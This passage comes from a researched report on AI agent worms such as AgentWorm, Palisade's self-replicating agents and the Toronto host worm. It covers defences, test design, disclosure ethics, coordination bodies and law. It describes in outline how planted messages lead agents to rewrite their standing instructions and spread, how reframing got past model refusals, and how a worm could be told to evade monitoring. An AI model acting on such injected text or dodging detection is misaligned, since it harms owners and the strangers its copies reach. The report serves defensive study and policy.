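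None of the 82 files turned on the sandbox, and only three of them restricted commands. None of the 36 backups or 14 active deployments used either defence. Many of the backups' owners had thought about security, since 29 of the 36 required a login to reach the agent. A login does not stop this worm, because the worm arrives in messages the agent already has permission to read.

The most important result on defences in the AgentWorm study is that OpenClaw already included a control that stopped the worm in every trial, but no observed deployment had turned it on.

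The survey is too small and too selective to give a rate for all users. It covers 50 real configurations, while OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies, and people who publish their settings may be less careful or more expert than other users. None of the 50 had the sandbox on. Even if they were a random sample, up to about 7% of all users could have it on. Still, most of the remaining copies are probably unprotected.

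Shared templates offered little protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 templates for SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, and found no security instructions in 55% of them. Almost none included an instruction for the agent to protect its own files. The paper gives the number as "fewer than 5" in one place and zero in another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to inconvenience. They found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one, a user who permanently approved a single harmless command had unknowingly approved the whole command shell. Another user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and gave up on the stricter version. These complaints explain why people avoid command approval, but they are not about the sandbox, which may be less well known. Zhang and colleagues recommend shipping OpenClaw with the sandbox on by default.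 That would protect people who never look at the settings, though some owners would turn it off as soon as it got in their way.

### Stopping saved text from coming back

Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, to break the sequence of writing, reading and acting that their worm depends on. It treats different kinds of text differently:

- **Standing instructions.** The agent cannot change them while it is running. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
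- **Ordinary files.** The harness marks a file as tainted if its contents came from outside or from a model that had read outside text. It does not load a tainted file into a model that can take risky actions. A separate program can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code.
- **Long-term memory.** New notes go into a waiting area that the agent does not load automatically. The harness moves a note into trusted memory only if it has a fixed format, an approved source, limited authority and an expiry date.
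- **New messages and web pages.** The agent may read them, but the harness then treats the model as contaminated. The model can still summarise or analyse text, but the harness blocks risky actions or asks for approval. These include running commands, sending messages and changing files that load automatically.

The two central rules are

tainted file + model reads it + model can take risky actions → refuse the read

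contaminated model + risky action → refuse, or ask for approval

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules. Hostile text can come either from a saved file, in which case the harness refuses the read, or directly from outside, in which case the harness refuses the action. The proof doesn't depend on the worm's wording, so in principle it also covers an attacker who knows the defence, which is an advantage over detectors and warnings.

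But the proof requires the harness to detect every such read and every risky action, keep its labels from one session to the next, and never let the model clear a label itself. The proof does not cover an agent that can reach its files by a route the harness does not monitor. It also does not cover cases where a person approves the wrong action, because it assumes that the harness blocks that action.

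The experimental evidence is much more limited than the proof. Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three platforms, against the attacks they had already demonstrated. They report that it blocked all of them and normal work continued, but they do not give the number of trials, a measure of the work completed or figures for delay. They also do not describe an attack designed to get around it.

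RTW-A could make the assistants most exposed to worms much less convenient to use. An email assistant reads strangers' messages and then sends replies, which is the combination that RTW-A restricts. Read strictly, the rules would require a person to approve each reply, or a separate check to clear the text first. People who approve dozens of routine emails a day may stop reading them carefully.

Other designs also control actions instead of judging text. Xiao describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues. One model turns the user's request into a program before a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Planted text can then affect the information the program handles, but should not add steps to it. Xiao discusses CaMeL because a text detector cannot know whether the user permitted a particular copy, but Xiao did not test CaMeL against a worm.

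### Slowing a host worm

Defenders already use many measures that should slow a host worm. Guan and colleagues recommend several of them, but their test network was undefended, so their results do not show whether the Toronto worm could overcome these measures.

**Patching and repair** remove the weaknesses a worm needs. Updates close flaws in software but do not correct mistakes such as default passwords, which the Toronto worm also used. Guan and colleagues suggest using language models to search a company's own network for both kinds of weakness. Administrators still have to check that a repair does not break anything. A worm as slow as Toronto's would leave some time for urgent repairs.

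**Network division** limits which machines an infected one can reach. If a company divided a network like Toronto's into three groups of 11 machines, a worm would still have ten possible targets in its own group and might infect most of that group, but it would need a permitted connection to get into the others. Division might therefore limit the final size of an outbreak more than its early growth. Staff and programs also lose connections, and administrators have to maintain the exceptions.

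**Access checks** on every request, often called zero trust, make it harder to move from one machine to the next. A check that also required a physical security key would probably have stopped the Toronto worm from reusing passwords, but not from exploiting a flaw in the program that performs the check.

**Detection of repeated behaviour** looks for what a worm does on each machine, whatever flaw it used to get in. The Toronto worm regularly contacted other machines through unusual network ports, installed its own login keys and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues identify these patterns as good targets for monitoring. Some administration tools also install keys on many machines, so an alarm triggered by that alone would produce false positives.

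The Toronto worm was easier to detect than a hostile one might be, because it did not encrypt its communications, disguise its code or remove its traces. Guan and colleagues warn that these patterns are specific to their prototype and that an attacker could instruct the same model to avoid detection. A monitoring system that caught this worm every time might therefore still miss a hostile one.

### What a convincing test would include

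A test should compare the same network with and without the defence, and measure spread separately from damage. For a prompt worm, the test should check whether later agents act on the message, as Xiao did, over several hops. For a host worm, the Toronto runs can serve as a baseline. The number of machines with working copies varied by about three from run to run, so 15 runs with a defence and 15 without would probably reveal a reduction of four machines or more. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network, which would let other researchers run this comparison.

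The agents or machines should also have ordinary work to do, including tasks that look suspicious, such as quoting a long email or installing keys on 20 servers. Researchers could then report how much work got done, how long it took and how often a person had to step in. They should choose any alarm threshold on one set of tasks and test it on another, since DonkeyRail's threshold did not carry over.

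Most importantly, the attacker should know how the defence works and have a stated number of attempts to get around it. The Hermes scanner had a perfect record until the researchers tried to get past it. Similarly, zero infections in 180 trials with a fixed worm would normally put the true infection rate below about 2% only for that worm.

Such a test is harder to justify for host worms, because researchers would have to build a worm that hides to learn whether monitoring would catch it. The Toronto team deliberately avoided building one. Researchers could reduce the danger by testing concealment separately, with a program that imitates a worm's traffic but cannot break into anything or copy itself. This would show whether monitoring detects the traffic, but not whether a worm could still spread while limiting its activity to avoid detection.

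## Whether to publish before a defence is in use

OpenClaw users could already have stopped AgentWorm by turning on the sandbox, but it was off in all 50 real configurations that Zhang and colleagues found. Publishing a paper about such a worm warns these users, but it also shows attackers how few of them have any protection. Researchers have to decide what to release without knowing whether users or attackers will act first.

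### What three teams released

| Team | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentWorm) | The method, the results and a "minimal implementation" | Key parts of the payloads |
| Air and colleagues (Palisade) | The code, instructions, set-up scripts and transcripts | Nothing that they mention |
| Guan and colleagues (Toronto) | The results, the planted weaknesses, the worm's eight stages, part of its planning loop and the containment design | The code, the model's name, most of the tools and the rest of the planning loop |

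Zhang and colleagues describe their release inconsistently. They write in the introduction that they have open-sourced a minimal implementation and the materials needed to reproduce the work, but in the ethics section that they are withholding key parts of the payloads and will settle the exact release with OpenClaw's developers. Both statements can be true if the public version leaves those parts out, but a reader of the paper can't tell how close that version is to a working worm.

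Palisade released the most, and The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* confirms that the code and transcripts are public. The release probably helps attackers less than it might seem, because the open-weight models and the harnesses that ran them were already public, and Air and colleagues did not tune either for the task. They mainly added instructions, scripts and some deliberately easy targets. An attacker could most easily reuse the instructions, because the team tried 22 versions and found that reframing the task could get past a model's refusal.

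The Toronto team, Guan and colleagues, also left out any improvement that would help the worm hide and that the experiment did not need. This is a stronger precaution than editing the paper, because even if the code leaked, it would not contain those features.

The model's name is probably the least important detail the team withheld. The paper gives the model's release year and the kind of GPU it fits on, so an attacker could try the likely candidates. The harness is harder to guess, and Guan and colleagues credit it with making a small model dangerous. But that conclusion also helps attackers, because it shows them where to put their effort. The team could not have withheld it without withholding the main finding.

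### The case for each policy

People easily dismiss a frightening result that they cannot check, which is a reason to publish the working materials with it. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Dmitrii Volkov explains that Palisade's work has to be "bulletproof" because it comes up at Senate hearings, whereas many AI papers come without code or data. He recalls that a viral Twitter thread attacked one of Palisade's results, and that its writer retracted the claim after Palisade showed them the data.

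Defenders can also run published code against their own systems. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, describes an earlier example. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code with their paper. They believed that imitating a malicious user would help defenders. This argument for publishing is strongest when the materials add little to what attackers already have, which is largely true of Palisade's.

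**It is better to publish the finding and withhold the instructions for reproducing it.** Guan and colleagues write in their FAQ that others, including criminals and state hackers, are probably doing similar research, so keeping quiet "would be unethical". Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, says in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that sharing the findings is the first step towards getting researchers, companies and policymakers to act.

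The team also wanted to correct the public debate, which it thought had mistakenly concentrated on the largest models and dismissed small ones. For that, people need to know that the worm worked, but most of them don't need to know how to build it. A company can divide its network and repair old weaknesses without seeing the harness.

**One policy is to wait until those affected can act.** A warning helps only people who can use it before attackers do. Anthropic applied this reasoning in April 2026 to a model, Claude Mythos, rather than a worm. It limited the model to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure, so that they could fix flaws before hackers exploited them, according to *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Zhang and colleagues partly follow this policy, since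 they reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw before submitting the paper and tie their final release to OpenClaw's repairs.

Waiting to publish works well if somebody can fix the problem by a known date. But waiting for a defence against the Toronto worm could delay publication indefinitely, because the worm uses many unrelated weaknesses. Papernot told The New York Times that only a perfectly secure system could defend against it, and that this is not currently feasible.

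Few people in computer science have openly argued that such worms should not be built or published. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) quotes Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, who said that recent events had made him and his colleagues question whether openness is always good. Hecht had co-written a proposal on how the field should handle potentially harmful research, but it called for more care, which falls well short of a ban.

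In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argue against creating dangerous new strains of influenza, because an accident could start a pandemic and safer experiments could do more for public health. The same reasoning applies to worms. Researchers have safer options, such as measuring separate abilities or setting up decoys. Accidents are also a risk, since even the careful Toronto team found a flaw in its firewall only after the experiments.

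But a ban would stop only people who obey it, as Fred Cohen pointed out in the 1980s. Without the Toronto worm, many experts might also have kept assuming that small models were too weak to drive a worm. The case for restraint is stronger now that the first demonstrations exist, because researchers would learn much less from another complete worm. Those who want to build one should be able to name a question that safer tests can't answer.

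### What attackers and defenders each gain

Most of the disagreement is about four quantities: how soon attackers would build a worm unaided, how much publication would shorten that time, how much sooner defenders would act because of it, and how many of them would act. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the ideas AI researchers have borrowed from computer security are especially suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. It is therefore better to estimate the four quantities for each case than to follow computer security's custom.

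In this invented example, 10,000 agents run on one platform, and attackers would have a working worm in month 12 without help. They would have one in month 9 if researchers published the finding, and in month 6 if researchers also published working code.

Suppose also that the platform has a setting that stops the worm, but nobody has turned it on. Some owners will turn it on once they take the threat seriously. They do this in month 6 if researchers publish. If researchers stay silent, these owners act in month 15, three months after the worm arrives. The table counts exposed agent-months up to month 18, where one exposed agent-month is one agent unprotected for one month while attackers have a worm.

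| Policy | No owner acts | 20% act | 70% act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 60,000 | 54,000 | 39,000 |
| Publish the finding | 90,000 | 72,000 | 27,000 |
| Publish working code too | 120,000 | 96,000 | 36,000 |

If the setting did not exist, no owner could act and the first column would apply. Silence would be best, because publishing would only bring the attacks forward. If the setting exists and 70% of owners would turn it on after a warning, publishing the finding is best. Publishing the finding is better than silence if more than 50% of owners would act. Publishing working code speeds attackers up more, so it is better than silence only if more than two thirds would act.

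The existence of a defence is therefore not enough to justify publication. If only 20% of owners act on the warning, silence is again the better policy. The hard part of the AgentWorm case is that nobody knows how many OpenClaw users would turn on the sandbox after reading about the worm. Most owners of the backed-up settings had set up a login, so many do respond to a danger they understand. But the complaints about command approvals show that some give up a protection once it becomes a nuisance.

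The platform's developers could do better than any policy in the table by quietly turning the setting on for everyone. If they did this in month 6 and the update reached 90% of agents, not publishing would leave only 6,000 exposed agent-months. This is a good argument for waiting briefly to publish when one developer can change the default.

The first column also assumes that nobody invents a defence in time. Guan and colleagues hope that publication will prompt people to start work on one sooner. If publication led to a defence that protected every agent by month 12, it would leave 30,000 exposed agent-months, half as many as silence. This comparison is more relevant to the Toronto worm than the 70% column, because no single setting stops the worm.

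### What the attacks of 2026 show

The first quantity, the time attackers would need to build such a worm on their own, is probably small. Palisade published on 7 May 2026 and the Toronto team on 2 June, so at least two groups were working on similar programs at the same time. Mike Wilkes, the security chief at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that if a defender has had this idea, attackers have presumably started on it too.

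But attackers may lack a reason to finish building a worm. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, expects them to use AI first to improve parts of their existing attacks, such as phishing and password theft. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, says in the New York Times article reprinted by The Star that AI systems are clumsy and do strange things that can set off security defences. A criminal who already makes money from ordinary break-ins may not want a slow, conspicuous worm.

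Google's findings of November 2026 are the best recent evidence of what attackers do with public tools. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, several groups carried out real intrusions using open-source AI agents made for security testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used one of these agents, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors.

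These findings count against publishing a complete and convenient worm, because they show that criminals use tools built for defence. They do not show how much time the tools saved them. Attackers could choose from at least five such tools, and some experimented with harnesses of their own. The findings also do not show how many companies used the same tools to find and repair weaknesses. A security-testing tool that many people maintain is also much easier to use than a research prototype that ran in one laboratory.

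Google also found an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the flaw was, then writes and runs an attack with no person involved. Even a quiet repair therefore gives attackers information about the flaw, which weakens the case for waiting to publish. This argument is weaker for a worm paper, because there may be no repair for attackers to study. Turning on a sandbox by default would also reveal less than a repaired line of code, since it would not show how a worm spreads between agents.

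Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python notebooks, within ten hours of the flaw's disclosure. Few organisations can install an update that quickly. If a paper on AI worms included code that worked against a popular platform's default settings, the platform's users might have no more time than that.

However, exploiting a disclosed flaw is much easier than rebuilding a worm from a redacted paper. The flaw is in one known program, while somebody who wants to rebuild the Toronto worm has to write a harness, choose a model and get many parts to work together. Even the finished Toronto worm exploited the Marimo flaw in only 13 of 27 attempts, although it could look up public information about the flaw. The ten hours are therefore a good reason to be careful about publishing code, but somebody working from a paper without code would probably need much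 longer to build a worm.

Published attack code also often fails. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work appeared online. Google describes a large volume of such code written by language models, and security staff had to check each example. Publishing supposed attack code therefore does not always help attackers, who have to sort through the same material. Unverified claims also take up defenders' time, which is a reason to favour papers that others can check.

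Publishing worm code can do harm even though most attack code fails, because a single working version is enough to cause damage. Researchers who build a worm also test it repeatedly, whereas the people who posted the PHP examples had apparently not made sure that they worked.

### The full-disclosure debate

People in computer security have argued about this for decades. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Bruce Schneier defended publishing the full details of flaws. In his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and software companies ignored them. Researchers then announced flaws without giving the details, and companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies began to fix flaws reliably only after researchers published the full details.

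Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Several worms had caused great damage that year, and he blamed researchers who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws those worms used. The best argument for withholding such instructions is still his point that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how to attack the flaw it repairs.

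Schneier says companies learned to dismiss announcements of a danger that left out the details. Guan and colleagues, the Toronto team, also withheld details, so companies may dismiss their warning too. But they gave much more evidence than a bare announcement, including results for each machine. Schneier himself took the first AI worm, Morris II, seriously without needing instructions for building it. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (March 2024), he called it "a natural extension of prompt injection" and passed on a description of how it worked.

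The comparison fits AgentWorm fairly well, because OpenClaw's developers can change its defaults and publicity could push them to do so. It fits the Toronto worm badly. Schneier's argument depends on putting pressure on a company that can issue a patch, and no single company is responsible for all the reused passwords and outdated programs that this worm exploits.

A published attack on one flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch, but a published harness for a worm could become more dangerous, because an attacker can put a better model into it every few months.

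### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic threat and which mutations to watch for. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* reports that *Nature* considered redacting its paper.

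The plan depended on getting the full methods to the health officials and scientists who needed them, but nobody set up a workable way to do this in time. Meanwhile, flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publication, and *Nature* and *Science* had published them by the end of June.

The dispute did not produce a lasting rule. Partnership on AI notes that in 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, despite concerns that others could use it to bring smallpox back.

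The most useful lesson for AI worm research is that redaction requires a working system for giving the withheld details to the right people, and such a system is hard to set up after a dispute has begun. The Toronto team was still working on one with its university when it published.

Publishing a worm is less dangerous than publishing a deadly flu strain. A worm can do great damage, but an owner can disconnect an infected computer, restore it from a clean copy and repair the weakness, which nobody can do with a population exposed to a new virus. However, withholding code achieves more than withholding a biological method, because making a virus from a paper takes a laboratory and trained staff, while anybody can copy a program at no cost.

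The US government also had a board that could review the flu papers before publication. Guan and colleagues found no established process for research like theirs and had to design one with their university.

### Checking a redacted result

Redaction makes the research much harder to verify. Without the model's name, the code or the full harness, nobody outside the team can repeat the Toronto experiment. Readers can check some of the totals against the published counts for each machine, but they can't check whether the harness made the difference.

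Guan and colleagues reply that others can replicate the work without a public release. They plan to let vetted researchers request the code for defensive work under a usage agreement. They also promise to release the test network and document their containment, so that others can judge how hard the worm's task was and test defences. In the longer term, they want the field to agree on what to redact and how to share the rest, drawing on biosecurity reviews and coordinated disclosure.

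Vetted access is a good answer if researchers can actually get it. Volkov's story about the Twitter thread supports it, since seeing the data changed the critic's mind, and Palisade could have shown it to that person privately. But much depends on who does the vetting. The University of Toronto has an interest in the reputation of its own research, so an outside body would be a better judge of requests, especially those from critics of the paper. The university would also need to decide what happens if a vetted researcher finds an error but can't publish the details that prove it.

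Refusing access to the Toronto code also carries a risk. A researcher who can't get it could build another worm and test the claim on the public test network. If an independent team succeeded, its result would be better evidence than a second run of the same program. But there would also be another working worm, on the servers of a team that may be less careful than the first.

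## Whom to tell when no single vendor can fix the problem

Coordinated disclosure works best for a flaw that one company can repair. Suppose a researcher finds that a photo program runs commands hidden in a picture. The researcher privately sends the company a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it, and the company checks the report. If the company doesn't answer, or many products share the faulty code, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which grew out of the team that DARPA founded after the Morris worm.

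According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify each report and then accept or decline the case. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact the company and plan a public note, normally for 45 days after the first attempt to reach it and ideally after it has released a fix. CERT/CC or the company also assigns the flaw a CVE number, which is a public identifier.

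The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, a rule it introduced in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, used to give companies 90 days to write a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish after 90 days, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. Three days later, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

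| Organisation | Deadline in December 2026 | Planned deadline | Flaws that are hard to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change listed | More time if a standard or a core part of an operating system has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | A date worked out with the vendor |

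Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws independently and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time than it did. But in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". CERT/CC also doubts that a deadline below 45 days would help. This dispute is about how fast somebody can write a fix. For an AI worm, it may be unclear who should write one, or whether a fix is possible.

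### Why an AI worm does not fit

The closest precedents are Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws made public in 2018. Project Zero gave processor makers extra time before disclosure because the flaws affected hardware from several of them. But only a few large companies made processors, and they could change their next designs while operating system companies released partial fixes. A prompt worm, by contrast, depends on models reading instructions and data as one stream of text. No company owns that design, and no standards body can order everyone to change it.

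The Toronto host worm raises a different problem because it used no secret flaw that researchers could report. It broke in through published flaws and mistakes such as default passwords. Keeping a flaw private protects people only while attackers don't know about it, and the new finding here was that a small model could exploit so many known flaws.

The model's developer could not have recalled the downloaded copies either. Guan and colleagues write that no single vendor controls the model, the hardware or the harness.

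### Whom the three teams told

Cohen and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about Morris II but said neither company was responsible. In their view, the worm exploited the way people build AI assistants, not a flaw in the models. OpenAI told *WIRED* in March 2024 that it was working to make its systems more resilient, and Google declined to comment. The researchers had written their own email client, so there was no obvious maker of a vulnerable assistant to notify.

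Zhang and colleagues had a clearer place to report AgentWorm. They reported it through the security section of OpenClaw's GitHub page before submitting their paper. In their ethics statement, they mention a repair process at OpenClaw, but no reply or finished repair.

OpenClaw's published policy suggests that reporting an AI worm to it might not lead to a fix. A May 2026 version of its security guidance lists attacks that rely only on prompt injection under "Not vulnerabilities by design". OpenClaw usually closes reports of these attacks without action unless the attacker also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. In August, the guidance still had a section with that title.

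The policy follows from OpenClaw's stated purpose. Its guidance is written for installations that one trusted person controls, and warns that strangers who can message an agent effectively share its permissions. OpenClaw deliberately lets agents run commands without asking by default. The guidance also includes a stricter configuration that denies the agent its file tools, which would probably have stopped AgentWorm from editing AGENTS.md. OpenClaw is open about these limits, but owners have to turn on the protection themselves, and most probably haven't.

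OpenClaw does treat some related problems as flaws. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw that let an agent under an attacker's influence change protected settings through a tool meant only for the owner. Rapid7 lists a similar flaw in versions before 2026.4.20 and names the sandbox policy among the settings at risk. On those versions, an agent with access to that tool might have been able to weaken the sandbox, the one built-in control that stopped AgentWorm. Neither advisory mentions the worm, but they show that OpenClaw accepts a problem as a vulnerability only if the agent crosses a boundary that the developers meant to enforce.

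The Toronto team spoke to its university and to "several Government of Canada entities", which it does not name. Guan and colleagues write that these conversations shaped their containment, the review before publication, what they published and their plans for access to the code. University officials could also help protect the equipment from theft. The team invited other governments to get in touch. This was closer to warning the authorities than to reporting a flaw, which makes sense because no single company could stop the worm. But Guan and colleagues do not say what any government body did with the warning, so it is hard to judge how much it achieved.

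### One finding and five recipients

Suppose a team shows in a closed laboratory that an add-on can make an agent copy a paragraph into its standing instructions and then recommend the add-on to other agents in a group chat. The team could report this to five kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train its next model to resist such instructions, and block abusive accounts if it runs the model itself | Change open-weight copies that people have downloaded |
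| Platform's developers | Turn on the sandbox by default, or stop agents from editing their standing instructions | Protect owners who never update |
| Add-on market | Search for add-ons with similar set-up steps and have a person review them | Stop the worm from spreading by message or web page |
| Owner of a machine | Turn on the sandbox and delete the paragraph from an infected agent | Protect other people's agents |
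| Coordinator | Agree on one publication date and find recipients the team has missed | Write or install the fix |

The team should probably tell the platform's developers first, because the sandbox stopped AgentWorm regardless of which model the agent used. It could then tell the market's operators and the model developers on the same day, since a change by one of them might reveal the attack before the others are ready.

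Owners are the hardest to reach. Nobody has a list of everyone who runs OpenClaw, and a message to more than 40,000 people would soon be public anyway. In practice, the team can warn them only by publishing.

The team also has to choose its own deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic's new limits cover flaws it reports to others, not generally those that outsiders report to it. The team could reasonably bring in CERT/CC after 15 days without a reply, the interval Anthropic now aims for, and publish after 45.

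If the platform's developers reply that they don't consider the attack a flaw, the team gains little by waiting for them. It could then publish the protective setting as soon as the other recipients are ready, and withhold the worm's text.

### Who decides before publication

University ethics boards mainly protect the people whom researchers study. Zhang and colleagues considered ethics review "not applicable" because they used artificial agents and no personal data. Under this normal reading of the rules, a board may never see an experiment whose worm could harm thousands of strangers if it escaped. Under US federal rules, boards also should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. Even a board that did review a worm paper might therefore leave out the main argument against publishing it.

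The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, was an attempt to close this gap for computer research. It adapts the principles of medical ethics and adds respect for law and the public interest. Under its voluntary guidelines, researchers should consider everyone their work might harm, including people who took no part in it but depend on an affected system.

Conferences have more power, because they can reject a paper. Guan and colleagues cite the ethics rules of USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference, as an example of the standards they followed. In their own statement, they identify the people affected, weigh the good and bad effects, list their precautions and explain why they went ahead. For a worm, these are much better things to ask about than whether the study had human subjects.

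But conference reviewers see the work only after the experiment, and sometimes after the public does. Guan and colleagues released their paper while it was still under peer review, so the reviewers could ask for changes or reject it, but not keep attackers from reading it. Outside the team, only the university is known to have reviewed the publication plan beforehand.

### What the law covers

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. Congress has since rewritten that provision, but permission is still central. Zhang and colleagues say the Act does not apply to their tests because they attacked only systems they owned, on a private network, and that argument is sound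 as long as the worm stays on that network.

The testers' liability is less clear if their agent attacks a stranger's machine that they meant to keep out of its reach, as happened several times in 2026. A prosecutor might struggle to show that the testers intended the access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent the machine's owner from suing.

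British law deals more directly with the tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a program intending it for use in an illegal attack. Supplying one is an offence even without that intent, if the supplier believes somebody is likely to use it that way. A researcher who keeps a worm in a laboratory faces much less legal risk than one who posts working code after writing that criminals would want it. Vetting the people who request the code would help show that the researcher did not expect misuse.

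The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places its duties mainly on manufacturers. They must adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Products will also need secure default settings, which could matter for the cheap TV boxes in Anthropic's worm tests.

The reporting duties began earlier, in September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A worm that has run only in a laboratory does not trigger this duty. The Act exempts much free software that nobody supplies commercially, so it may require little of a volunteer agent project.

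### Proposals for a better system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a common system for passing each report to everyone affected. The common system would suit a prompt worm well, because the team in the example above would not have to work out which model developers and markets to contact.

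The main practical objection is volume. According to ITPro, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. A channel that accepted every kind of AI failure would need many reviewers, and its collection of attacks that still work would be a target for theft.

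CERT/CC already shares reports before publication with trusted companies, experts and operators of critical infrastructure, including companies whose own products are not vulnerable. But it can decline a case, and as of December 2026 no single channel appears to connect model developers, agent platforms and add-on markets.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page is a smaller measure that could be easier to copy. It lists the company, product and deadline for each report while the details are still private. If a similar notice were published about an agent platform, businesses that build on it would know to expect an urgent change, but attackers would also know where to look.

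**Independent review of containment.** Guan and colleagues recommend that outside experts review the containment plan separately from the scientific paper, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the test. The flaw they later found in their own firewall is a good reason to do this. Review would cause some delay, and few people know enough about both AI agents and virtual machines to do it. But reviewers could check most of the plan without the worm's code, so the review need not spread dangerous details. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have turned to METR to review past incidents, which is useful but comes too late to prevent them.

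Guan and colleagues propose shared rules on what to withhold and which vetted researchers may see it. These rules would be hard to turn into a fixed list, which would date quickly as models improve, so they would have to set out how to decide and when to decide again. As of December 2026, they appear to remain a proposal.

Pinto (2026) reports in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* that Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the Toronto paper, also wants universities to examine new models for cybersecurity threats before public release. For an open-weight model, this is the developer's last chance to act on a warning. The testers would need a strong attack harness, which they would have to guard as carefully as they would a worm.
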